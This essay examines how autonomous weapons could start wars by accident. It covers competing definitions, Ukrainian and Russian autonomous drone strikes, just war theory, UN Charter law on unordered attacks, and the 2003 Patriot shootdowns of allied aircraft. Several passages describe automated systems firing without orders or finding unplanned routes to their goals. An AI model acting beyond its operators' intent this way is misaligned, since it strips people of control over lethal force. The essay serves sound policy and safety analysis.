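# How Autonomous Weapons Could Start a War by Accident

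## What is an autonomous weapon, and what is an accidental war?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Armies have long had simple ones, such as landmines. More recently, small drones that search an area and choose a target have reportedly appeared in the war in Ukraine. An accidental war is one that starts from an event no responsible leader ordered. Because an autonomous weapon needs no order for each attack, it can attack when nobody wanted it to, and the state it hits may think the attack was deliberate. Hacking or the weapon's own software could cause such an attack. The weapon might even attack the state that owns it, a possibility the philosopher Peter Asaro raised in 2008.

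### Where official definitions differ

In Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, the US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition explicitly includes weapons that an operator can override. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses almost the same words, according to the Hindustan Times article *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, and adds that the user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. This matters for accidental war because an owner who does not know what the weapon will hit cannot warn anybody about it.

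The philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and point out how broad it is. It does not require artificial intelligence. Missile interceptors, anti-radiation missiles (which home in on radar emissions) and landmines all fit it, and read literally, it would even cover a combat dog.

Britain long used a much narrower definition. Its 2017 military doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed Britain to declare in the same document that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. The Ministry of Defence loosened the wording in 2022, but it remained stricter than the American definition. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the strict wording served a political aim. Such wording could also cause trouble in a crisis, because a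 government could truthfully tell a rival that it has no autonomous weapons while its ships carry guns that meet the American definition.

A third definition comes from government experts who meet in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of arms. Their 2026 text defines *lethal* autonomous weapons and adds a requirement to the American definition: the weapon must be able to engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood think this narrows the definition very little, because debris from an intercepted missile can also kill people. No treaty is based on the text yet. Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) that the convention's members gave themselves two years in November 2026 to develop an instrument, but could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding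 one.

The American definition is the most useful here because it does not depend on how sophisticated the weapon is. Some scholars would require an autonomous weapon to learn while in use. Lundgren and Wood note that this requirement prejudges the debate, because a weapon that rewrites its own program in the field almost certainly could not pass the tests armies must run before fielding it. The requirement would also exclude weapons with fixed programs, which can cause trouble too.

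### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers classify weapons by what the human still does. With a person *in* the loop, someone must approve each attack. Many Ukrainian and Russian attack drones now work this way. An operator finds and designates a target, and software flies the drone for the last seconds, keeping it locked on to the target even after jamming has cut the radio link. With a person *on* the loop, the weapon attacks unless someone vetoes it. Phalanx, the US Navy's automatic gun for shooting down incoming missiles, belongs in this category when a sailor stands ready to stop it. With people *out* of the loop, nobody takes part in the attack after the weapon is activated. The landmine is the oldest example in service.

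The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) treats the difference between "on the loop" and "out of the loop" as one of degree. It classes Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome interceptors and automatic sentry guns as out of the loop, even though humans can oversee all of them. It uses the sentry gun to explain why. A commander can switch the gun off, but once it is running it both selects and engages whatever moves in its area, and it does so much faster than a human watching it can react. Because a human needs time to veto an attack, whether a weapon counts as on or out of the loop may change with the situation. A sailor who could stop Phalanx from firing at a slow aircraft might not have time to stop it from firing at a fast missile.

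### Four kinds of conflict, and the chain behind one of them

Suppose two rival states patrol the same strait with armed drones.

- *Accidental war*: one state's drone mistakes a coastguard cutter for a warship and sinks it, and within a day the two navies are fighting although neither government had ordered a shot.
- *Inadvertent escalation*: one government sends its drones forward to protect a convoy, and the other takes the move for the start of an invasion and strikes them.
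- *Unauthorised attack*: a base commander sends the drones against the rival's port in defiance of his orders.
- *Deliberate war*: a cabinet wants the strait and orders the drones to destroy the rival's fleet.

These terms overlap. If an unauthorised attack leads to a war, that war is accidental by the definition above, because no responsible leader ordered the act that began it. An accidental war will also usually involve inadvertent escalation. The drone sinks the cutter by mistake, but the admiral fires back on purpose, and the other side then reads his shot as more serious than he intended. "Accidental" therefore describes only the trigger, and later decisions may be deliberate.

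One stray shot is not a war, and several more things have to happen before it becomes one:

1. A weapon attacks without orders.
2. The other side notices, and judges who did it and why.
3. People or machines respond with force.
4. The fighting continues after the mistake could be known.

An accidental war requires every link in this chain. If the victim never learns who fired, or correctly concludes that it was a malfunction, the matter may end in an apology and compensation. If both sides shoot for an hour and stop after talking by telephone, they have had a bloody incident, not a war. The last link is easy to forget, and it is demanding because the fighting must continue after leaders have had the chance to find out that nobody meant the first attack. They keep fighting because they do not believe it, or because their own dead now matter more to them than how the fighting started.

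The expected number of accidental wars per year is *n* × *a* × *r* × *c*, where *n* is the number of unordered attacks on a rival in a year, *a* is the chance that the rival notices one and blames the owner's government, *r* is the chance that the rival then responds with force, and *c* is the chance that the fighting continues after the mistake is discovered. With made-up values of 20 attacks and chances of one in ten, one in five and one in ten, that gives 0.04, or an average of one war every 25 years. Nobody knows the real values, but the formula helps show how a single feature of a weapon can raise several factors at once. Cutting the radio link, for example, stops the operators from calling off a bad attack and leaves them with no record to show the other side afterwards. A change that doubled all four factors would raise the rate sixteenfold.

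Hacking or the weapon's own behaviour can produce the first link. A hacker may take control of the weapon or feed it false signals (spoofing), such as a false satellite position, so that a weapon that is working properly attacks the wrong thing. Even without an intruder, the weapon may have a fault, or it may misidentify what its sensors pick up, as happened when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003. It may also meet a situation its designers did not foresee. The legal scholar Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, puts most weight on that last possibility, arguing that systems built by machine learning can find ways to their goal that nobody planned and nobody can fully predict. An outside observer may be unable to tell a hacked weapon from a malfunctioning one, and both look like a weapon that somebody ordered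 to attack.

### What armies field in late 2026

Defensive guns and interceptors that fire on their own have been in service for decades. Offensive weapons are now becoming autonomous too, because of jamming. Both armies in Ukraine jam radio signals so heavily that many remote-controlled drones fail before they reach their targets. A drone that needs no control link avoids this problem and doesn't reveal its operator's location.

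So far the common answer has been the kind of drone already described, in which software takes over only for the last stretch. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy, and both sides use it routinely, according to the Hindustan Times. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. In trials that month, the ministry required each drone to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. The ministry maintains that a human decides to use the technology. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian firm, sells a bolt-on module for as little as $150 and claims that it multiplies hit rates by two to five.

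Drones that choose their own targets are in trials. Ukraine said Russia had been testing them over Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said his country's forces were testing AI target selection in Russian-annexed Crimea, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation.

The larger programmes elsewhere give a person more control, at least for now. In June the US Air Force ordered two models of uncrewed jet into production, aiming for more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade to fly alongside crewed fighters. It describes the first ones it received as semi-autonomous, and in October an F-22 pilot gave one of them tactical directions in flight, which its software carried out. That aircraft has also switched between two companies' autonomy software in mid-air. A rival therefore cannot tell from the airframe how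 much the aircraft is allowed to do alone, and the answer may change within a month. In January Chinese state television showed what it said was one soldier controlling a swarm of more than 200 drones, but nobody has independently verified the claim. Israel reportedly uses software to propose targets, which a human then approves, though its military disputes that description.

### Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia

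Two cases stand out as evidence that drones have already killed people no human had picked as targets, though one is easier to check than the other.

*New Scientist* reported in June 2026 on a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar two years earlier. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the drone maker Aero Center, described the test at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. He said a military unit had launched ten quadcopters in what he called Terminator mode. They flew three to five kilometres to a set stretch of the front in about ten minutes, then began searching for and attacking targets. The operators had no video and could not intervene. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that he gave the result as "a couple of soldiers, one truck", based on piloted drones that flew over afterwards.

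Nearly all of this account comes from Kokhanovskyy, who told reporters he was not there, according to Glavnoe's *No operator and no communication*. The Ukrainian news site Главком reported in *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* that no video of the attack exists. The later flights could show bodies and a wrecked truck, but on an active front other weapons might have caused both, and an overflight cannot show what the quadcopters attacked and missed. Kokhanovskyy also has an interest in the story, since he is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones and wants Ukraine to relax its rule that a human must confirm the final attack. The story could still be true, as the hardware was well capable of a one-off test of this kind. But others have repeated the claim with growing certainty. Although Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) still attached an "if true",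 by November Castellanos-Jankiewicz was stating as fact that at least two combatants had died.

The evidence for an earlier possible case is even weaker. A 2021 UN report suggested that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 quadcopter might have attacked autonomously in Libya, but nobody confirmed a death.

The Zaporizhzhia case has physical evidence. On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian Molniya drones flew towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. One failed to get round a nearby building, hit the wall of an apartment block and exploded near people sheltering there. Three civilians died: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. The *New York Times* published its investigation on 24 August. According to the Ukrainian account, the operators sent the drone to the petrol station without choosing a target and left its software to find one, most likely the propane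 tanks.

The table sorts the main claims by the evidence for them, using the accounts in Meduza, the Hindustan Times and the news site The Insider.

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Drones of this type carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for robotics | Reporters saw two wrecks and photographed the module in each; Nvidia identified it from the photographs |
| The drones had cameras but no antenna for an operator, and sent no radio signals | Ukrainian officers and specialists who examined the wreckage |
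| The module held terrain images for navigation and code listing the kinds of object to attack | Ukrainian specialists who read the unencrypted memory |
| The drone that killed the three worked in the same way | Ukrainian officials; its wreckage does not appear in the *Times* article |

The case depends on the third row. A camera, a computer and a missing antenna are consistent with an autonomous weapon, but equally consistent with a drone that flies to a fixed point by comparing the ground below with stored images, much as cruise missiles have done for decades. Only the code distinguishes the two, and the analysis of the code comes from Ukraine, a party to the war. Ukraine did show outsiders some of the hardware, and Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous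 targeting killing civilians. The Ukrainian account is probably right, but it has not been independently confirmed.

Both cases bear on the second link of the chain, the judgement about who attacked and why. Neither could have started a war, since Russia and Ukraine were already fighting one, and in both the operators launched the drones on purpose. Ukrainian specialists could work out what the Zaporizhzhia drone was looking for because pieces of such drones survived and the Russians had not encrypted the memory. The findings reached the public seven weeks after the strike. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that when a drone flies without a link to its operator, nobody can verify what it saw or targeted, even afterwards. That goes a little too far, given what the specialists say they recovered, but the side under attack held the evidence. If the same thing had happened between two states at peace,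 the government that launched the drone would have had no video or wreckage to show that it had meant something else.

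## Is an attack that nobody ordered an act of war?

Asaro's 2008 chapter "How Just Could a Robot War Be?" examines how armed robots fit into just war theory, which philosophers wrote with human soldiers and rulers in mind. The theory sets moral conditions for going to war (*jus ad bellum*) and for conduct in it (*jus in bello*). Asaro uses the American philosopher Michael Walzer's version from *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977).

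A government has to meet every one of the conditions for going to war. The international-ethics scholar Roff (2015), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Jus ad Bellum Proportionality*, lists six:

- *Just cause*: the state has a reason that can justify killing, above all defence against aggression.
- *Right intention*: it fights for that reason, and doesn't use it as cover for, say, annexing territory.
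- *Proper authority*: a body with the right to declare war, today a sovereign state, takes the decision.
- *Last resort*: the state has tried the reasonable alternatives, such as diplomacy.
- *Probability of success*: fighting can achieve the just cause.
- *Proportionality*: the good that the war will do is at least as great as the harm.

Philosophers usually judge weapons under the rules for conduct in war, because the justice of a cause doesn't depend on which weapons an army uses. Critics also object to autonomous weapons under the rules for going to war, which Blanchard and Taddeo (2022), in *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*, take as a sign of how disruptive these weapons could be. They quote one such critic, Asaro, who holds that one of the strongest moral aversions to robot soldiers comes from the fear that leaders will find it easier to take an unwilling nation into war.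 But according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Peter Mario Asaro*, he concluded that the weapons are neither completely acceptable nor completely unacceptable under Walzer's theory.

Asaro fears a war that some leader wants. An accidental war raises a different problem, because all six conditions apply to a decision and nobody decided on the attack that starts it.

### A drone sinks a patrol boat

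Suppose a state keeps an armed drone over its sea border, with standing permission to fire on boats that cross it and behave like attackers. One night the drone sinks a neighbour's patrol boat on the neighbour's own side, killing six sailors. No officer ordered the attack, and nobody had time to stop it. An hour later the neighbour's cabinet meets to decide whether it was aggression.

One minister might judge the incident only by what happened. Walzer treats aggression as a violation of a state's territory or sovereignty, and here an armed aircraft has crossed a border and killed members of the neighbour's forces. The neighbour has lost exactly what it would have lost in a deliberate attack. Another minister might argue that aggression is a crime, and that a crime normally requires somebody who chose to commit it. On this view, the aircraft's owner has caused a terrible accident and owes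 a great deal for it, but has not attacked anybody.

Asking who did it fits the rest of just war theory better, because right intention, authority and last resort apply only to an act that somebody decided on. But the neighbour may still defend itself, just as a man may defend himself against a sleepwalker who attacks him, even though the sleepwalker is innocent. The boat's crew would therefore have been justified in shooting down the drone, whatever had gone wrong inside it.

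What the neighbour may do next depends on how much danger remains. If other drones of the same type are still in the air and the owner can't or won't recall them, the neighbour may have to hit their airfield to protect its other boats. Once the drones are on the ground, a strike would no longer protect anyone. A full war would fail at least two of the conditions, because the neighbour has not yet tried talking and because preventing one more malfunction is too small a benefit to justify thousands of deaths.

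The cabinet has to apply these conditions to what it knows at the time, when a malfunction may look just like the start of an invasion. Ministers who reasonably but wrongly believe that an invasion has begun could apply all six conditions in good faith and still start a war against a country that never chose to fight.

Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, thinks the condition of proper authority causes the most trouble. Only a political community may decide to enter a war, and when no human takes part in a weapon's decisions, it becomes unclear who is responsible for them. Phillips mostly considers wars between states and armed groups, but in one of his scenarios, which is close to the border drone case, a state has deployed unsupervised weapons in peacetime against groups it is not yet fighting.

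The drone's owner could answer that its government did exercise authority when it approved the patrol and the rules for opening fire. That is partly right, since governments have for centuries given border guards similar standing permission to shoot. But neither the guard's permission nor the drone's extends to starting a war.

Sparrow (2007) argues in *Killer Robots* that a just war requires somebody who can answer for what happens in it. When an autonomous weapon commits what would normally be a war crime, he considers holding its designers, the commander who sent it or the machine itself responsible, and finds none of these options satisfactory. His argument is about atrocities during a war, so it applies to the patrol boat only by extension. It still suggests why the neighbour's anger may fall on the whole state, since there is no officer to court-martial and only the government is left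 to blame.

### What counts as an armed attack in law

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the use of force between states, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The question under the Charter is therefore whether the sinking was an armed attack, not whether it was an act of war. When Leys (2020) surveyed the field in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, he found only two papers that applied these rules to autonomous weapons in any meaningful way.

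Before the neighbour can lawfully strike back, it needs a "yes" to each of these questions:

1. Was the sinking grave enough?
2. Can it be an armed attack if nobody intended it?
3. Was it, in law, the owner's act?
4. Is force necessary to answer it, and is the amount of force proportionate?

The leading judgments on how serious a use of force must be to count as an armed attack come from the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. In *Nicaragua* (1986), a case about American support for rebels, the court distinguished armed attacks, the gravest uses of force, from lesser ones such as a mere frontier incident. In 2005, a commission that dealt with claims between Eritrea and Ethiopia held that local clashes between small infantry units are not armed attacks, even if people die. Leys notes that the lawyer Christine Gray criticised that ruling.

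*Oil Platforms* (2003) suggests the opposite. The United States had destroyed Iranian oil installations in the Persian Gulf after a missile hit a tanker and, some months later, a mine damaged the frigate USS *Samuel B. Roberts*. The court rejected the American claim of self-defence but did not rule out that mining a single military vessel might be enough to trigger the right. The sinking of the patrol boat falls somewhere between the infantry clash and the mining of the frigate, and a competent lawyer could argue either side.

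The court has been less clear about intention. In *Oil Platforms* it observed that the missile had allegedly come from more than 100 kilometres away, so whoever fired it could not have aimed it at the particular tanker it hit, only programmed it to hit something in Kuwaiti waters. The court also found no proof that whoever laid a mine that struck another ship had specifically meant to harm that ship or other American vessels. Lawyers disagree about whether these remarks make intention a requirement for every armed attack, or only helped the court decide whether the United States had been the target. If intention is a requirement, a malfunctioning drone's strike cannot be an armed attack. The court's description of the missile would also fit many autonomous weapons that work as designed.

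Leys reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *Nicaragua* the court treated sending armed bands into another country as an armed attack, but supplying them with weapons as something less. If an autonomous weapon is legally a weapon and not a soldier, he argues, then the damage it does without a commander's direct order may give the victim no right of self-defence. He adds that the court has repeatedly suggested that naval mines fall short of an armed attack.

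This argument is weak. The weapons in *Nicaragua* went to a separate group that made its own decisions, whereas the drone belongs to the owner's own forces. In the passage on mines that Leys quotes from *Oil Platforms*, the court also left open the possibility that mining one warship might suffice. Leys expects some scepticism and offers courts two alternatives. They could consider how much damage the weapon did, or they could treat small attacks of this kind like border clashes, so that the owner is responsible but the victim may not shoot back. Such a rule might well stop some accidents from turning into wars, but a government that has just lost six sailors would find it hard to accept.

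Under the general rule in the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. If a base commander attacks a port against orders, his country is therefore responsible for the attack.

Leys thinks governments will make use of the fact that a drone is not a member of the armed forces in the way a sailor is. A government could claim that the drone had acted outside the authority given to it, and outsiders could hardly check, since armies have good reasons to keep the limits of that authority secret. Leys says a state would have an interest in making this claim, but does not decide whether it would be correct. The claim ought to fail, because the owner's navy chose to put the drone over the border, and the navy is part of the state. If the lack of an order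 broke the legal link between the state and the attack, any government could escape responsibility by automating its forces.

### Honest mistakes

Both sides can make an honest mistake. The drone may have fired in "self-defence" on a boat that posed no threat, and the neighbour may then use force to stop an invasion that isn't coming. Leys argues that neither mistake is an excuse, because force in self-defence must be necessary to respond to an armed attack, a test that the *Oil Platforms* judgment calls "strict and objective". Some scholars think a state's beliefs at the time can still matter. Leys expects autonomous weapons to push the law further towards the objective test, because an investigator can ask a soldier whether she thought she saw a gun or fired by accident, but cannot usefully ask a drone.

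The state that claims self-defence also has to prove the facts, which may be impossible for some weapons. Leys gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches for enemy radars and dives into them. If a Harpy attacks because a radar has locked on to it, and no other Israeli unit has recorded the signal, the explosion destroys the only evidence that could have justified the strike.

Under an objective test, the neighbour could be in the wrong. If it bombs the drone base after the owner has grounded the fleet, the force was unnecessary, even if the cabinet sincerely believed otherwise. Each government could then tell its people that the other had broken the law. This matters even if no court hears the case because, as Leys points out, people are readier to fight when they believe another country has illegally used force against them. The legal dispute could therefore prolong the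 fighting after both sides know how it began.

### If the owner apologises, or somebody hacked the drone

Suppose the owner's prime minister calls within the hour, explains that the drone malfunctioned, grounds all the others and offers compensation. The owner is still responsible for six deaths. But the neighbour no longer has an attack to stop, and it has an obvious alternative to fighting, so it has little case left for using force.

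Leys thinks that blaming a technical glitch can help leaders in both capitals, because it makes backing down less politically damaging at home. He points to 2019, when Iran shot down an American drone and President Trump suggested that a "loose and stupid" officer had done it by mistake. Such an explanation apparently doesn't have to be true to work. Leys also cites India and Pakistan, whose governments have found a way to step back from border clashes by telling their own publics untruths about them.

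The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed a more formal version called "war torts". A state whose autonomous weapon did unlawful harm would owe compensation but need not accept moral blame. Crootof designed the idea for atrocities that cannot count as war crimes because a machine has no intentions. Leys would extend it to weapons that fire first by mistake, so that a government could pay the sailors' families without admitting to aggression.

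But a guilty government can make the same telephone call. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) describes how a government might pass off an attack as a provably unavoidable exception. It could cite the halting problem, a theorem that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop running. As the paper notes, this excuse misuses the mathematics. The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but engineers can still test a particular drone, and an admiral can still keep it 50 kilometres from the border.

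A neighbour that has already heard a government say that nobody ordered an attack will probably doubt the claim, and doubt it more each time it is repeated. The government can make the claim more believable by taking steps that a government planning an invasion would resist, such as grounding its drones where the neighbour can see them and handing over the flight log. But if the drone had no link to its operators and sank with the boat it hit, there is no log to hand over.

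If agents of a third country took control of the drone, chose the boat as its target and fired, the attack was the third country's. The drone's owner is also a victim, though it may have been careless. Any right of self-defence is against the third country, and a strike on the owner would hit a state that attacked nobody.

Spoofing is harder to classify. If the third country feeds the drone a false position, the drone may misjudge which side of the line a boat is on and sink it. The drone is still working as built and on its owner's mission, but it is acting on false data from another state. Leys thinks both hacking and spoofing may put a weapon outside any meaningful control by its commanders, which gives the owner another argument that the act was not its own. That argument is much stronger for a hacked drone, which somebody else was steering, than for a spoofed one, which its owner armed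 and sent out to rely on signals that others can fake. In either case, these arguments can't restrain the neighbour until it finds out what happened, which is technically difficult and may take weeks.

### Roff's case against robot wars, and a reply

Roff starts with a war that a government fights on purpose. An aggressor threatens another state's territory, and the threatened state considers sending only autonomous weapons to stop it. Roff argues that this war would fail the condition of proportionality, even though the defender has a just cause and risks none of its soldiers.

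Part of Roff's argument is that an attack on a machine is damage to property, and American law does not allow people to kill in defence of property alone. Phillips replies that the state is defending its territory, not its robots, an answer Roff anticipates. Leys also rejects the comparison with domestic law, but he thinks Roff has noticed something important. If an attack threatens only a machine, and shooting back would endanger people, proportionality may require the machine not to fire. By that reasoning, the neighbour would have a much weaker case for force if its patrol boat had carried no crew. The law is unsettled, however, and the *Tallinn Manual*, an expert guide to the law of cyber operations, assumes that an attack on property can also be an armed attack.

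Roff's main argument is that governments add up the costs of war over too short a time. She divides a war into rounds and defines its proportionality as

*P* = Σ (*b*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ),

where *b*ᵢ is the benefit in round *i* and *h*ᵢ the harm. The war is proportionate only if *P* is at least zero. Benefits count only if they belong to the just cause, such as keeping one's territory, while foreseen harms of every kind count, including harm to countries that take no part. With made-up numbers, a first round fought by machines might bring a benefit of 10 and a harm of 4, which looks excellent. If it also leads to a second round with a benefit of 3 and a harm of 12, *P* is −3 and the state should not have begun.

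She gives two reasons to expect later rounds to go badly. The first is that people who face machines may conclude that the enemy doesn't think their lives are worth risking a soldier for, and the hatred this provokes makes peace harder to negotiate. As evidence, she cites American drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, which helped militants recruit. Of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, 67 ended in a negotiated settlement, whereas two-thirds of civil wars ended in surrender or destruction, and she expects this hatred to make wars between states end more like civil wars. The second reason is that other countries will rush to arm themselves with the same weapons.

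Roff calls her arguments conjectural, and it is a long step from strikes on militants to a war between two armies. Leys objects that lawyers define proportionality more narrowly, comparing the force and damage on each side but not the distant consequences. Phillips observes that any lopsided war breeds resentment and that an aggressor has no claim to be appeased. He also expects little rash use of autonomous weapons, because the states able to build them are large, stable democracies with plenty of oversight. That expectation is less plausible now, given the Ukrainian evidence about the Russian drones over Zaporizhzhia and how cheap guidance modules have become.

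Blanchard and Taddeo reply to a broader group of objections, in which they include Roff's and Asaro's. These objections share the idea that autonomous weapons will cause more wars by reducing what a country loses by fighting. The roboticist Noel Sharkey argued that the fewer body bags a leader expects to come home, the less there is to deter him from starting a war.

They argue that the version based on proportionality requires a calculation nobody can make. A government can barely forecast one war, let alone how each war in a series will affect the length and severity of the next. They borrow Walzer's point against the Prussian general von Moltke, who thought it kindest to end a war quickly. If both sides drop their restraint, the war may turn out shorter or longer, and there is no general rule. They also complain that both sides of the debate confuse proportionality with precision. Using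 a precise weapon doesn't make a war proportionate, because proportionality has to be judged over the whole war. They answer those who fear a rush to war with "rush to what?", because new weapons change what war is and they doubt that anyone can usefully compare the number of wars before and after.

Asaro fears that autonomous weapons could make it easier for leaders to take unwilling nations to war. Blanchard and Taddeo answer that a leader who goes to war before trying the alternatives has broken the duty of last resort, whether or not the weapons made it easier to persuade the nation. They therefore find fault with the leader rather than the principle.

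Their point about forecasting weakens Roff's formula, since nobody knows what number to enter for harm in the later rounds. But a government that cannot estimate *P* cannot claim that it is above zero either. The answer to Asaro is correct, but it would reassure few people who live under such leaders. Blanchard and Taddeo grant that the practical worry is pressing. They point to NATO's bombing of Kosovo, where commanders kept their pilots safe at high altitude and so shifted the risk onto civilians, in a war that critics say was not a last resort.

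These arguments concern wars that somebody chooses because war has become easier to wage or to sell to the public. Nobody ordered the attack on the patrol boat. The drone would have sunk it even if everyone in both capitals had dreaded war, so the attack did not happen because war had become easier to wage. Blanchard and Taddeo also cannot blame the first shot on a leader who ignored the principle of last resort, because no leader was considering war. They mention escalation only briefly, as an unwanted effect of new technology that calls for vigilance and as something that myths about precise weapons can encourage.

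They conclude that the rules for going to war are not the best ones for judging autonomous weapons. That may well be true of accidents too, for a reason they do not give. The danger to the patrol boat began when the owner stationed an armed drone on the border in peacetime. This was neither a decision to go to war nor conduct in a war, so neither half of Walzer's theory covers it.

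## How can a weapon open fire when nobody meant it to?

The Pentagon calls an attack like the one on the patrol boat an *unintended engagement*, meaning that the weapon hits something its operators did not intend to hit. An enemy can cause one by deceiving the weapon's sensors, but weapons also go wrong without enemy interference. The causes differ enough that fixing one may not fix the others, and real accidents usually combine several.

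The simplest cause is a mistake in detecting or identifying an object. Software compares measurements from a radar or camera with stored descriptions and labels the object as, for example, an "aircraft" or a "missile". The sensor may report an object that does not exist, or the software may mislabel a real one. Designers can reduce false alarms by making the software require stronger evidence before it applies the label "missile". It will then miss more real missiles, and no setting eliminates both errors.

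Mistakes are more likely in conditions that nobody tested. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, the defence analyst Scharre (2016) describes eight F-22 fighters whose computers all shut down as they crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The crossing was predictable, but testing had not revealed how the software would respond to it. Software that learns from examples may also make mistakes very unlike a person's. In an experiment Scharre cites, image classifiers identified patterns resembling static as animals or other objects with more than 99.6% confidence, although they generally classified images about as well as people do. A rule that a weapon may fire only when its software is 99% sure would not have prevented such mistakes.

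Ordinary software bugs are another possible cause. Scharre says the software industry averages 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and that rigorous testing can cut this to 0.1 to 0.5 in some cases. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, so even the lower rate would leave 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most would never matter, but some bugs do cause failures in combat. In 1991, a software problem kept an American Patriot air-defence battery in Saudi Arabia from firing at an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 Americans, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. A different bug could make a weapon fire when it shouldn't.

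A weapon can also open fire because it correctly follows badly written instructions. Suppose the border drone is told to fire on any boat that crosses the line at speed and doesn't answer the radio. A smuggler with a broken radio fits that description. Scharre describes a version with higher stakes, in which an autonomous drone on patrol during a crisis destroys a real enemy radar when its commander wanted no shooting at all. Accuracy tests would not catch this fault, because the drone hit the kind of object its makers built it to hit.

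The remaining causes involve the operators. The US Army psychologist Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, defines automation bias as unwarranted over-reliance on automation, which leads people to stop checking and do what the machine recommends. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) Operators can also misunderstand which mode a weapon is in and give an order with an effect they didn't expect. Both problems contributed to the best-documented cases, which happened in the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

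### Two aircraft over Iraq

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and missile launchers. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its two main modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The Army took the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where almost nothing friendly would be flying during a nuclear war. But over Iraq and Kuwait, Patriot had to pick out a few missiles among many allied aircraft.

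Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile on its screen, coming directly at the battery. The crew's equipment sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and it fired, killing both airmen.

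The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry, lists several contributing causes:

- *Criteria*: the programmers had based the description of an anti-radiation missile on the many types available worldwide, so it was very broad. A Tornado coming in to land matched it. The inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected what Iraq actually had.
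- *Identification*: the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that gave no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery did not have the codes loaded.
- *Communications*: the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery, so it lacked the wider picture that might have shown a friendly aircraft coming home.
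- *Training*: crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had little practice in recognising false alarms.

The crew could have waited, and the inquiry concluded that the computer would probably have changed the label as the Tornado's flight path changed. But waiting would have seemed reckless to people who believed a missile was about to hit them. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. A person took part in this decision, but he could add little protection because almost everything he knew came from the machine he was supposed to check.

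After the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before firing again. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, according to Hawley, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Near the expected target, the interceptor switched on its own seeker. With no missile to find, it homed in on a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

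According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command said in its official summary that two batteries and a command centre had each mistaken the jet itself for a missile, and that the centre had then ordered two missiles launched. In Hawley's account, by contrast, nobody decided to fire. His explanation of the mechanism is more convincing, because he worked on the Army's later study of the human errors and because Central Command's summary never explained how operators could mistake an aircraft for something much faster. But he was writing long afterwards. The accounts also differ about blame. Hawley says that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who failed to abort the missile in flight, whereas Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. Both may be true if a senior commander rejected the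 recommendation.

According to Central Command's summary, the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. Agreement between two observers is good evidence only if one can be wrong without the other. If the same interference reached both radars, the second report gave the command centre no new evidence.

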